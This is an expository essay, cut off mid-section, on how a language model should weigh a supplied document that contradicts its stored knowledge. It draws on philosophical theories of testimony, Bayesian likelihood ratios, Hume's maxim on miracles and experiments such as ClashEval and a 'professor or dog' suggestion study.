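# When a document contradicts what a language model knows: the epistemology of testimony as a standard

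## Stored knowledge, supplied documents and testimony

A language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer questions because the most likely continuation of a question is often its answer. Some answers come from what the model learned in training, others come from a document that a person or a search tool has placed before the question, and the two sources sometimes conflict.

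In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of the US House Administration Committee. GPT-4o answered 1975 when given only the question, and 1976, the correct year, when also given a Wikipedia article that included it. The researchers then changed only the year in the article. With 1965 in the article, GPT-4o answered 1965. With 1987, it answered 1977, which was neither in the article nor its earlier answer. With 1899 or 2053, it went back to 1975.

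Apart from the year, the articles with 1976 and 1965 were the same, so the text gave few clues about which to trust. Always following the document gives 1965 for the second article, while always following memory gives 1975, which is wrong every time. Across the whole set of 1,294 questions, when only the remembered answer was right, GPT-4o took the document's wrong answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, 31%. When only the document was right, both followed it in about 90% of cases. Those models are old now, but the difficulty isn't specific to them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites earlier work with a commercial search engine in which about 70% of the retrieved passages lacked the answer and the model was right in 47.4% of the conflicts.

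People face the same problem whenever someone tells them something that contradicts what they believe. Philosophers since at least David Hume, in the eighteenth century, have argued about when to believe what one hears or reads. Their answers, together with probability theory and the logic of belief change, give a standard for what an ideal reasoner would do with the article about Thompson. Applying that standard to a program requires some care with terms.

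### Two routes to an answer

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the program, so that it better predicts the next token in a huge quantity of text. A trained model is likely to continue "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest", an example from Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*. Bigger models retain more. In the Pythia family, the share of simple facts recalled correctly rose from 13% in a version with 160 million weights to 53% in one with 12 billion. The weights contain no list of capitals that an engineer could open and correct, and Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, names the cost of retraining as the obstacle to correcting such knowledge.

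*Stored knowledge* is whatever a model can answer from its weights with no document supplied. Papers call it parametric knowledge, because the weights are the model's parameters. The word "knowledge" is used loosely here, since stored answers can be false, as GPT-4o's answer of 1975 is. They can also contradict one another when the same question is phrased in two ways.

A *supplied document* reaches the model more simply, as text in its input. In retrieval-augmented generation, which is common in products that search the web, a search engine finds pages, ordinary software pastes their text beside the question, and the model computes its next token from the combined text. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also counts user instructions and tool outputs as knowledge supplied at the moment of use. Papers call such text the context.

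*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) uses P_θ(a | q) for the probability of answer *a* given question *q*, and P_θ(a | q, c) for the probability of that answer given both the question and the context *c*. θ stands for the model's weights, which are the same in both cases. Reading the article changed GPT-4o's answer from 1975 to 1976 without changing its weights, so it should answer 1975 again if asked the same question in a new conversation without the article. A person usually remembers some of a correction after reading it, but a model retains nothing unless somebody later trains it on the text.

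This also affects measurement. The same paper asks for the remembered answer while the document is still in view, and acknowledges that the answer is therefore not independent of the document. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the question separately, without the article.

### What "the model believes p" means

In what follows, "the model believes p" means that the model has a stable tendency to answer p, with a probability that someone can estimate. The phrase doesn't imply consciousness or conviction.

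One way to estimate the probability is to ask the same question many times and count. If 80 answers out of 100 are "1975", the estimate is 0.8. Another is to read the token probabilities directly, where the developer exposes them. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, turn this into a definition of credence, the philosophers' word for strength of belief. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model, add up the probabilities of every continuation that amounts to yes, and call the sum A. Do the same for no, and call it D. Then

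credence in p = A / (A + D).

Dividing by the combined probability of yes and no excludes evasions. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to forms of yes, 0.2 to forms of no, and 0.2 to remarks about being an AI that can't comment. Its credence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. As its inventors admit, the definition covers only what a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

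One can also simply ask the model for a probability, and there is decent evidence for doing so. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social-science experiments. From some of a model's responses they inferred a single number, its supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the other responses. For highly capable models, the predictions put the outcomes in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. For the best of these models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models did much worse on both measures, and "belief" describes them less well.

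A model's tendency to answer from memory or from a supplied document may not be stable. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Changing only the wording of the question (one version began "Of course, the capital of...") moved the rate of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. They conclude that the balance between memory and context isn't a fixed property of a model. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports a related concern from Herrmann and Levinstein, who want any attribution of belief to meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, rather than rest on a single verbal report. So an answer to one prompt is weak evidence of a belief, much weaker than the same answer across many wordings.

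It also makes sense to assign the belief before reading to the model's weights, and the belief after reading to one *instance*, meaning the weights together with the text in the current context, because an answer can depend on that text. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out some reasoning, then asked several times for a probability based on the same piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had happened to write.

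### Whether rational norms apply at all

A norm of rational belief is a requirement such as "don't believe both p and not-p". Hofweber and colleagues take seriously the objection that it is a mistake to hold a program to such a norm. They distinguish irrational things, which fail a standard that applies to them, from *arational* things, such as toasters, to which the standard doesn't apply.

They argue that some models, like a toaster, have no beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas nobody is at fault for imagining something false. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states do their job when they predict the text well, even if the text is false. Truth isn't the standard for these states, so they aren't beliefs. They shouldn't be consistent either, because the text of the internet is inconsistent.

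Hofweber and colleagues don't extend this verdict to the models people normally use. Developers train those further on human ratings, and the ratings can reward truthfulness. Once truth is part of what the internal states are for, requirements of consistency apply, and so does the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability. (They allow that raters reward what the raters think true, which is not quite the same thing.)

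The argument for the second requirement uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), so a lower score is better. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. If the claim is true, the score is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, and if it is false, the score is 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1 as the laws of probability require, score 0.405 if the claim is true and 0.605 if it is false, so they are better in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that score better whatever the facts are.

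But the rules that matter most for reading are those for changing one's beliefs on new evidence, and Hofweber and colleagues hold that these don't yet apply to language models. They argue that it's unclear what evidence would be for a system that neither perceives the world nor learns from others in communication. The changes of belief they discuss are retraining and direct editing of the weights, both of which are made to a model from outside.

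A document in the input looks much more like testimony than like either of those, and Smolin and Wilder treat it as something that can give one instance a different belief from another. The standard can be used before this dispute is settled, because it can grade the answers whatever the model is. The Brier score uses only the stated probabilities and the facts, so it would work as well on a barometer. If an ideal reasoner with the same stored information and the same article would give 1976 a probability of 0.9, and a model gives it 0.3, the model's answer is worse than it could have been, to the detriment of whoever relies on it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models are "not themselves knowers" and that responsibility for a claim lies with the person using the system, which gives that person all the more reason to want the grades. The grades can't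 establish that a model with poor ones is *irrational*. That would take something like the argument about truthfulness, which one can reasonably doubt.

### The document as testimony

In philosophy, *testimony* includes much more than statements made in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives several definitions. C. A. J. Coady's strict definition requires that the speaker have the competence to state the matter truly and offer the statement as evidence to people who need it. The altered article about Thompson doesn't meet this definition, because nobody competent offered 1965 as evidence. Jennifer Lackey adds a hearer's sense, in which a communication counts as testimony if the audience reasonably takes it to convey the information, whatever its author meant. Much of a model's input was written by people who never had a model in mind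 as a reader, so this report uses a broad sense, in which testimony is any statement, spoken or written, that someone offers or uses as a report that something is so. An instruction to answer in French is part of the input but is not testimony. Philosophers disagree about whether believing testimony requires positive reasons to trust the source or only the absence of reasons against it.

The *prior* is the probability that the reader gives to a claim before seeing the document. *Source reliability* is the probability that what a source reports, on a given kind of question, is correct. It is defined by kind of question because a site can be excellent on Olympic records and poor on drug doses. Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability for combining a prior with a report.

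A *knowledge conflict* occurs when a supplied document and a model's stored knowledge give different answers to a question. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model's output departs from the facts or from its input, and names newer information as a common cause of conflict. Two documents can also conflict with each other, which is often the harder problem for a reader trying to settle a question.

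### What a model should believe, and what it does

What a reader should believe after seeing an article is a normative question, while what GPT-4o answers after seeing it is a descriptive one. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, find the same division within philosophy, between a traditional theory of knowledge that sets out the conditions for knowledge and a "naturalized" one that studies how knowledge actually forms and changes.

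Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested language models against norms for how evidence should affect confidence. One norm is that irrelevant evidence should leave confidence unchanged. They gave models science questions, each with a passage that belonged to a different question. Contrary to this norm, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and GPT-4o's from 0.93 to 0.86. The comparison is a bit loose, since the confidence applies to whatever answer the model gave, and the passage may have changed the answer as well. GPT-3.5's accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%, which an irrelevant passage shouldn't cause either.

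A model can also repeat a claim without believing it. *Don't Pick a Winner* records an answer that begins "According to the provided information". Such an answer is correct if the text contains the claim, even when the claim is false. Someone who asks what year the article gives for Thompson's chairmanship should be told 1965 if that is the printed year, but someone who asks when he became chairman wants the true year. Many prompts don't make clear which kind of question they are asking, for instance when they tell the model to answer from the page. An experimenter then can't easily tell whether the model believed the document or only followed instructions.

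This discussion covers the model only as a reader. Whether people should believe a model's output is a separate subject with its own literature.

An ideal reasoner with a document in hand has several questions to settle. May it believe an unknown author without some reason to think the author reliable? If so, how far should the report change its belief, given who made it and how likely the claim was beforehand? The document may not contradict what the reasoner believes, because the two may be about different people with the same name. Or they may disagree only because the world has changed since training, and the old answer used to be right. If there is a reason for doubt, does it suggest that the claim is false, or only that the evidence for it is no good? If many sites carry the same claim, how much should the reasoner go by the content and how much by the sites, and what if a source gains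 from being believed? Should an authority's view replace the reasoner's own or be weighed with it? If a new fact conflicts with older beliefs, which of those should the reasoner give up? For a language model, there is also the question of whether its training rewarded finding the truth or finding the answer in the passage.

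## An unknown author's notebook: must trust have reasons?

Sam is walking through a forest when he sees someone drop a book. He can tell from her appearance that she comes from another planet, but he knows nothing about her kind or her world. After losing sight of her, he picks up the book, which looks like a diary in English. He reads on the first page that tigers have eaten some of the author's people during their exploration of Earth, and he believes it.

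Lackey (2006) uses this case in *It takes two to tango* to argue that a hearer needs positive reasons for trust. She stipulates that the report is true, that the author wrote it reliably and that the language really is English. Sam has no reason to believe or disbelieve any of this. For all he knows, the aliens normally deceive their readers, or their "diaries" are what we would call science fiction, or the language is "Twenglish", in which the sign for "not" affirms a statement. Lackey therefore calls his belief irrational.

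In another case, a traveller who has just arrived in a foreign country asks a man in the street for directions, and he tells her that her hotel is three blocks down the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she knows next to nothing about him, yet seems justified in believing him. Each of the two main theories of testimony handles one of these cases easily and has trouble with the other.

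### Trust that needs reasons

Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if

- (a) the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these reasons don't themselves ultimately rest on testimony, and
- (b) the hearer has no undefeated defeater, meaning no reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true that survives everything else the hearer knows.

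The view goes back to David Hume. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* quotes his 1748 claim that our confidence in witnesses comes only from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and of how facts usually match reports. On this view, testimony "reduces" to other sources of belief. A listener hears the words, remembers that such reports have mostly been right, and infers that this one probably is too.

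*Global* reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Such evidence is hard to get without going in a circle. Someone who wants to check Alice's report may have to ask Bill, then ask Carly whether Bill is trustworthy, and so on, in a chain that either returns to Alice or never ends. Coady found several places where Hume himself, in describing our experience of people's reliability, used evidence he had from other people.

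James Van Cleve replies that he has personally checked thousands of reports, for instance by finding beer in the fridge after someone told him it was there. He thinks it doesn't matter that he has checked only a small proportion of his beliefs, so long as most of the checks came out well. His argument requires the checks to be a fair sample, but people check reports about fridges far more often than reports about quantum mechanics or ancient Greece. For a similar reason, Elizabeth Fricker objects to treating testimony as one category, since a friend can be very reliable about his own taste in music and unreliable about politics.

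Fricker defends *local* reductionism, which requires only reasons to trust this speaker, on this occasion, about this kind of thing. A hearer can get these without checking all of human testimony. If a friend says he has a new puppy, you can go and look, and after several visits like this you have a track record for him. The traveller has no track record for the man in the street, though, so local reductionists seem forced to say that she shouldn't believe him. Tim Kenyon answers that a hearer who knows nothing about a speaker can still use the context. The traveller knows, for example, that people usually know the streets they walk in and gain little by misdirecting tourists. This seems to me to describe most travellers correctly, but it makes her reasons for trusting him depend on much earlier experience, some of which she surely got from other people.

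Small children have much less experience. Alvin Plantinga imagines a five-year-old whose father tells him that Australia is a large country that takes up a whole continent. The child doesn't reason that his father's statements have usually been true, and he couldn't have reasoned that way about the first things anyone told him. Van Cleve accepts the consequence that such beliefs are justified only pragmatically, not epistemically, which is a serious drawback for a theory. Lackey replies that if children can't appreciate reasons for trusting someone, they presumably can't appreciate reasons against it either, so condition (b), which her opponents also accept, is no easier for children to meet.

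Tomoji Shogenji has a better answer to both the circle and the children. A child learns what words mean by noticing what people say when, for instance, a dog is in the room. Those observations also show that people tend to say "dog" when there is one, so anyone able to understand testimony already has some evidence that it is credible. Later, almost every expectation a person forms relies partly on things other people said. Each time an expectation turns out to be right, the credibility of testimony gets a little more support, even if no one set out to test it.

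### Trust by default

Anti-reductionists reject condition (a). They hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if the hearer has no undefeated defeater, so the traveller may believe the stranger simply because nothing counts against him.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, based this right on two natural tendencies. People tend to tell the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and to believe what others say, which he called the principle of credulity. He thought they also have some natural sense of when not to trust a speaker. He observed that credulity is strongest in small children and that experience then limits it. If it resulted from reasoning and experience, it would grow along with them.

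Two modern arguments try to avoid relying on facts about human nature. Coady argues that nobody could interpret a group of Martians without assuming that their utterances mostly fit their surroundings, so any testimony we can understand must come from generally reliable speakers. Peter Graham replies by imagining a community of honest people whose faulty memories give them mostly false beliefs about anything out of sight. They understand one another, but most of what they report is false.

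Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept whatever is intelligible and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that reason is a guide to truth. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this argument would work equally well in a world where most speakers were unreliable, and it's hard to believe that people there would be entitled to the same trust.

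The main objection to all these views is that they would make hearers gullible. A reader of an anonymous blog often has no evidence about whether the blogger is reliable. Laurence BonJour's example of a clairvoyant makes the objection more precise if we replace the clairvoyant's visions with a speaker's reports. Everyone agrees that hearers shouldn't believe a report if they have strong evidence that it is false or that its source is unreliable. BonJour thinks that anyone who accepts this should also say that hearers shouldn't believe a report when they have no evidence about its source. That step is open to doubt. Christopher Green points out that courts deny a fraud victim's claim if the victim had reasons for suspicion, but not merely because the victim had no reason to trust the fraudster.

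The alien notebook is the hardest case for anti-reductionists, and Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* tries to show that they can agree with Lackey's verdict. Sam is an average adult who knows many ways testimony can go wrong and knows that he has never dealt with an alien. If the author were human, he could dismiss the possibility that the writing only looks like English, because experience has taught him how improbable that is. He can't dismiss it here, so he ought to have doubts, and a doubt that one ought to have is a defeater.

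Perrine tests this by changing the case. In one version, Sam finds the diary without seeing who dropped it and naturally takes the author to be human. In another, Sam is four years old and doesn't know how testimony can fail. Perrine thinks Sam gains knowledge in both versions. The second verdict is hard to accept, because it implies that a reader who understands less about error is entitled to believe more.

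Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, objects that defences of this kind bring reductionism back, since background information now justifies the belief, and concludes that only Burge's version of non-reductionism survives. Perrine can reply that experience raises the standard for adults and helps them meet it, while the basic right to believe comes from testimony itself. But then reductionism and non-reductionism recommend almost the same conduct for experienced adults, and differ mainly about readers who know very little.

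### Watchfulness and divided labour

Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson add a requirement to anti-reductionism. Besides having no defeaters, the hearer must be sensitive to them, so that if there were signs of trouble, the hearer would notice and stop believing. This excludes Quinn, a character of Lackey's who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but he would have believed him despite massive evidence that Kevin was lying or joking.

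Fricker had argued that only her side could demand such monitoring, and she has disputed Goldberg and Henderson's claim that anti-reductionists can demand it too. The disagreement may be mostly about who gets to use the label "anti-reductionist". Either way, a duty to monitor is useful only to the extent that hearers can carry it out, and some social psychologists find that people are rather bad at telling when a statement is false.

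Other philosophers combine the theories. John Greco explains why with a dilemma. Testimonial knowledge is too hard to get if it requires the hearer to have good inductive evidence, and too easy if it doesn't. He requires positive reasons when information first enters a community from outside, but not when members pass it on to one another. Fricker has proposed requiring reasons from adults but not from young children. Lackey requires the speaker to be reliable in fact and the hearer to have some non-testimonial reasons, though these need only be strong enough that relying on what the speaker says is not irrational.

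David Barnett describes a driver who hears about one road from Rebecca, who is reliable, and about another from Umar, who isn't, with no reason to prefer either of them. He uses the case against theories that base justification partly on the speaker's reliability. It would be odd if the driver were justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, having done the same thing both times. Lackey's division has the same odd consequence because it includes a condition on the speaker.

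### A page with no author

Suppose software gives a model the article about Frank Thompson Jr. with its title, publisher and address removed. The text gives 1976 as the year he became chairman, while the model's stored answer is 1975.

A global reductionist would ask whether the model has evidence that written reports are generally true, while a local reductionist would ask whether it has evidence that this page is true. The model might point to the page's sober tone and exact dates, which resemble the context that Kenyon lets the traveller use, but it learned from other texts that such features go with accuracy. A prompt can also supply a track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the model gets a log of twenty weeks of reports from two informants, Oren and Teo, and has to count how often each was right and name the one it would ask. The log is also a document, so a strict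 reductionist would still want to know what supports it.

An anti-reductionist holds that the model may believe the page unless it has a reason not to. In a knowledge conflict it always has one, because its stored answer is a reason to think the page is wrong. So this default right to believe settles only cases where the model has no stored answer. In a conflict, the right makes the page count as evidence, which the model must still weigh against its stored answer, 1975.

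Perrine's treatment of the diary whose author Sam never saw fits the unattributed page fairly well. The model knows a lot about human writing, including hoaxes and satire, so it can dismiss some far-fetched possibilities but should keep the ordinary ones in mind. Output in an unfamiliar format from an unknown automated system would be closer to the alien's notebook, so the model would have more reason to withhold belief.

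Goldberg and Henderson's requirement is the easiest to test, because researchers can give the same model the same page with one sign of trouble added, which they can't do with a person who has already read it. Wu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they changed the year in the Thompson article. GPT-4o rejected 1899 and 2053, so it wasn't quite like Quinn, but it accepted 1965. Kim and colleagues found more generally that models respond inconsistently to conflicting evidence, although correct evidence produces high confidence and accuracy. A model that notices only absurd dates has some of the required sensitivity, but not enough to catch ordinary errors.

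Under Lackey's hybrid view, GPT-4o's belief in 1976 would be acceptable and its belief in 1965 would not, if the unaltered article came from a reliable source. But the model had almost the same text both times, so the case is like that of Rebecca and Umar. Anyone grading how well the model reads should therefore use only the hearer's half of Lackey's condition. The speaker's half matters to someone who wants to know whether the model's answer amounts to knowledge.

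### Testimony on both sides

The following argument is this report's own.

1. The factual answers stored in a text-trained model derive mostly from what people reported in writing, and so from testimony.
2. When a page contradicts a stored answer, testimony therefore contradicts testimony.
3. A model that has processed nothing but text has few reasons for trusting either side that don't ultimately rest on testimony.
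4. So on most questions of fact, condition (a) of reductionism leaves the model justified in believing neither.

If the argument is right, a theory that demands reasons for trust doesn't favour a model's memory over a page by an unknown author, because relying on memory also means trusting authors the model usually can't name. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that training preserves the general patterns of what people write better than it preserves who wrote what. Memory and the page needn't have equal weight, since a stored answer may reflect thousands of documents and the page is only one.

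The first premise claims only that the model's stored answers derive from testimony. Much training text is fiction, instruction or code, and nobody told the model anything in the way the stranger told the traveller. Reynolds writes that a model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". But deriving from testimony is enough for the premise, because condition (a) excludes reasons that *ultimately* rest on it. One could object that people are in the same position, since few of them have measured Australia. That's largely true, but people have checked some testimony by looking for themselves, as in Van Cleve's fridge example, and a text-only model never has.

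The third premise is the most doubtful, because a model has several ways of checking a claim without taking anyone's word for it. If a page gives 17 × 24 as 418, the model can work out that the product is 408. If a page says that a man born in 1920 died in 1975 at the age of sixty, the model can tell that something is wrong, but not whether the error is in one of the dates or the age.

A model can also answer the same question many times and see whether the answers agree, but this is much weaker evidence. Reynolds says a real check must not simply reproduce the error it is supposed to catch, and a false belief stored in the weights will tend to turn up in every sample. Running code is a better check. If a page claims that a function sorts a list, a model with access to an interpreter can run the function and look at the output, which depends on what the code does rather than what its author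 said about it.

Feedback in training is another kind of reason. Developers often reward a model when its program passes tests or its proof satisfies a proof checker, so the correction doesn't depend on a person's opinion. Reynolds grants that this ties the trained model's answers more closely to the facts, but only on the matters the tests cover, and only as they stood during training. A model that learned arithmetic from a checker still can't determine whether a current figure is right. Human approval is a more doubtful case, because when raters haven't looked the answers up or tried them out, the feedback again relies on testimony.

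Shogenji's point about expectations raises the question of whether a model's predictions in training could confirm the credibility of testimony, as everyday life does for a child. Those predictions confirm that texts agree with other texts. A child's expectations are tested against actual dogs, whereas a model's are tested against more sentences, and a large body of consistent propaganda would confirm itself equally well. Sometimes the text does contain the facts it describes. Reynolds discusses Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. But a list of Othello moves fixes the position of every piece, and no body of text fixes the history of House committees in that way.

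The third premise therefore holds for some subjects and fails for others. In mathematics and programming, a model can have good non-testimonial reasons, so even a strict reductionist could let it trust its own answer over a document's. It has almost no such reasons for the year of Thompson's chairmanship, and searching the web would only add more testimony. A reductionist would have to tell the model to suspend judgement on most of history, geography and the news, which would make it useless as a reader.

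This result comes from the ban on reasons that rest on testimony. Without the ban, the model has many reasons to use, such as what it has learned from text about which publications print corrections. Hume would rightly call this circular. Comparing sources can still expose a bad one, because a source that keeps contradicting all the others loses credibility, but it can't expose an error that they all share.

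### Credulity without Reid's guarantee

Reid's defence of trust relies on a match between hearers who are naturally inclined to believe and speakers who are naturally inclined to tell the truth. Plantinga says explicitly that this match is contingent. On his account, testimony counts as evidence because human beings are designed to trust and live among speakers who are generally truthful.

A model's readiness to believe a page comes from training, for instance on exercises in which the passage always contains the right answer. The people who wrote the pages it reads later had no part in that training, and nothing matches their honesty to the model's credulity. So Reid's argument doesn't apply to models as it stands. A developer could create the match deliberately, by training the model on true and false pages in roughly the mixture it will meet in use. Whether the resulting trust was appropriate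 would then be a question of fact, and the answer could change whenever the mixture in use changed.

Reid also held that experience limits a child's credulity over time. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve this way, because a correction lasts beyond the conversation only if the product stores it and loads it into later ones.

Children also have outside protection. Goldberg argues that a small child can gain knowledge from testimony partly because parents screen out bad sources and notice defeaters that the child would miss. A search engine that filters out fraudulent sites, or a developer who chooses which databases a model may read, could do something similar. The model's trust would then be reasonable only for sources that someone actually screens, and many users don't know which sources those are.

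In the broad sense of testimony, a page counts even if its author was writing for somebody else. But some philosophers think it matters whom a speaker addresses. On their assurance view, a hearer's justification comes at least partly from the speaker's assurance, a kind of guarantee given to the person addressed, and nobody gave the model one. Lackey replies with the example of Evelyn, who eavesdrops as your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say, so it's hard to see why your belief should be any better justified than hers. A model reading a page meant for others is in Evelyn's position.

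The page may not even have a human author. Green gives the example of a computer-generated phone call reporting suspicious activity on a credit card. One can surely learn something from the call, whether or not a machine can testify in the strict sense. Besides, *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) observes that claims about the speaker's side of testimony do not settle the dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists, because that dispute is about what hearers need.

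The intended reader still matters as a clue to what kind of text a document is. Christina Van Dyke and Japa Pallikkathayil objected to the alien case that a diary contains much that nobody should take as a factual report, however reliable its author. Perrine responds by replacing the diary with a captain's log. Models often receive text that isn't meant as a factual report, such as invented customer records for testing software, or a chapter of a novel saved without its cover. A date in such a file gives a model no reason to change its answer about the real world, even if the file's author is honest.

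## A suggestion from a professor or a dog: how far a source should move a belief

A student with a four-option exam question thinks that option C has a 10% chance of being right. Then a professor tells her that the answer is C. She has to decide how much to raise her estimate, and presumably she should raise it less if the suggestion comes from somebody's dog. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small language models suggestions of both kinds, and the models moved a long way towards the suggested answer in both cases. We need a rule for how far they should move to tell whether they moved too far.

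### The likelihood ratio

Let H be the claim that the answer is C, and let E be the event that the source names C. The probability that both hold is P(E) × P(H | E), and it is also P(H) × P(E | H), so

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

The same equation holds for not-H. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), which is usually hard to estimate, and gives Bayes' rule in its odds form:

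P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

The first bracket is the prior odds on H, before the report. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the report is if H is true as if H is false. Their product is the odds after the report. In *log-odds* (the natural logarithm of the odds), a report adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, whatever the reader believed before.

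Now suppose the source names the right option with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong ones. If C is right, the source names it with probability r. If C is wrong, the source has to make a mistake, which has probability 1 − r, and then has to land on C out of three wrong options. That gives (1 − r)/3, so the likelihood ratio is

r / [(1 − r)/3] = 3r / (1 − r).

For a professor who is right 70% of the time, this comes to 2.1 / 0.3 = 7. The student's prior of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 7 gives odds of 7 to 9, or a probability of 7/16, about 0.44. So she should still think C is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though her source is usually right. The answer would be 0.7 only if she had started at 0.25, with no opinion of her own. If she initially gave the other options 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, those probabilities fall proportionally to about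 0.38, 0.13 and 0.06, so C is now her best guess.

If r = 0.25, the ratio is 1 and the student's belief should not change, because such a source does no better than picking at random. If r is below 0.25, the report counts against C. A source that is right only 5% of the time would lower the student's probability for C from 0.10 to about 0.02.

The 3 in the formula is the number of wrong options, so a source of the same reliability should move a belief further when there are more of them. Suppose there are 21 possible years for the page that gives 1976 as the year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman. If the page is right 90% of the time, the ratio is 20 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 180, and a model that had given 1976 a probability of only 0.05 should now give it about 0.90. This assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong years, which is seldom true.

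### Hume's test for miracles

Hume weighs the same two things in *On Miracles*, without the algebra. When someone says he saw a dead man restored to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the witness should "deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened. His maxim is that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the miracle itself.

Millican (2017), in *Hume's Maxim against Miracles*, puts this into symbols. Let m be the probability of the event and f the probability that testimony of this kind is false, and assume that f is the same whether or not the event occurs. A true report then has probability m(1 − f) and a false one f(1 − m), so a true report is more probable exactly when m is larger than f. If the event has one chance in a million and the witness is wrong one time in a thousand, a false report is about a thousand times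 as probable as a true one.

The philosopher John Earman saw nothing to admire in the maxim. In a passage that Millican (2013) quotes, he takes it to mean only that one should believe in the miracle when its probability, given the testimony, is above one half. That is correct but unhelpful. Comparing m with f seems to me somewhat helpful, though, because one can estimate both before anyone has testified.

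The comparison works when the witness can only affirm or deny, but it fails badly for lotteries. Suppose a newspaper reports the winning number in a lottery with a million possible numbers, and gets it right 99% of the time. The printed number had a prior of one in a million, far below the paper's 1% error rate, yet readers are right to be 99% sure of it. A mistaken paper could have printed any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so the likelihood ratio is about 99 million. That is more than enough to overcome the prior, but the witness to the resurrection has no comparable advantage.

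Another worry is that people rightly stop believing a man who tells one tall story after another. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* argues that each story supports only its own event, while they all support the hypothesis that he is a liar. A single report of one improbable event doesn't have this structure, so the ordinary calculation with a prior and a likelihood ratio still applies.

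GPT-4o's rejection of 2053 as Thompson's year fits Hume's test, since no ordinary page is reliable enough to overcome the prior against that date.

### A dog's opinion on exam questions

Guo and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in many subjects. They tested Qwen 3.5 2B from Alibaba, Gemma 4 E2B from Google and SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face, all of which write out some reasoning before they answer. For each model they chose 800 questions and one option per question, right or wrong, so that the model's probabilities for the chosen options covered the range from 0 to 1. Then they added a suggestion such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?", or replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog".

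They ran every question 500 times without a suggestion and 500 times with each one (200 times for SmolLM3), and counted the final answers instead of asking the models how confident they were. Qwen alone gave about 1.6 million answers. The shift for each question is the log-odds of the suggested option with the suggestion minus its log-odds without.

The average shift was nearly constant for options that the model had given a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The proportions among the other three options also stayed roughly the same. Both results match Bayes' rule for a reader with a fixed opinion of the source, so the change had about the right form.

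The size of the dog's effect is harder to defend. The professor's suggestion added 3.86 units on average in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma, and the dog's added 2.40 and 2.08. The friend's suggestion had about the same effect as the dog's. By the formula, a suggestion should add 2.40 units if its source answers 79% of exam questions correctly, and 2.08 if its source answers 73% correctly. One of SmolLM3's chains of reasoning included the inference that the user was probably not an expert but the user's dog was.

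The models were much easier to sway on some questions than on others, and these were largely the same questions for every source. The shifts produced by the dog and the friend had a correlation of 0.86 in Qwen and 0.89 in Gemma. The researchers could predict a model's response to one source on a question much better from its responses to the other two than from that source's average effect. A careful reader might also trust a source more on some questions than on others, but there is little apparent reason for a dog and a friend to be experts on the same ones.

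### When the prompt gives the accuracy

One could defend the models on the grounds that they were not told how often a dog is right. So Guo and colleagues ran a second experiment on Qwen and Gemma, with 200 questions each, in which the prompt described an independent predictor that is correct with a stated probability and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options with equal probability. They varied only the stated accuracy. The formula comes from this description of the predictor.

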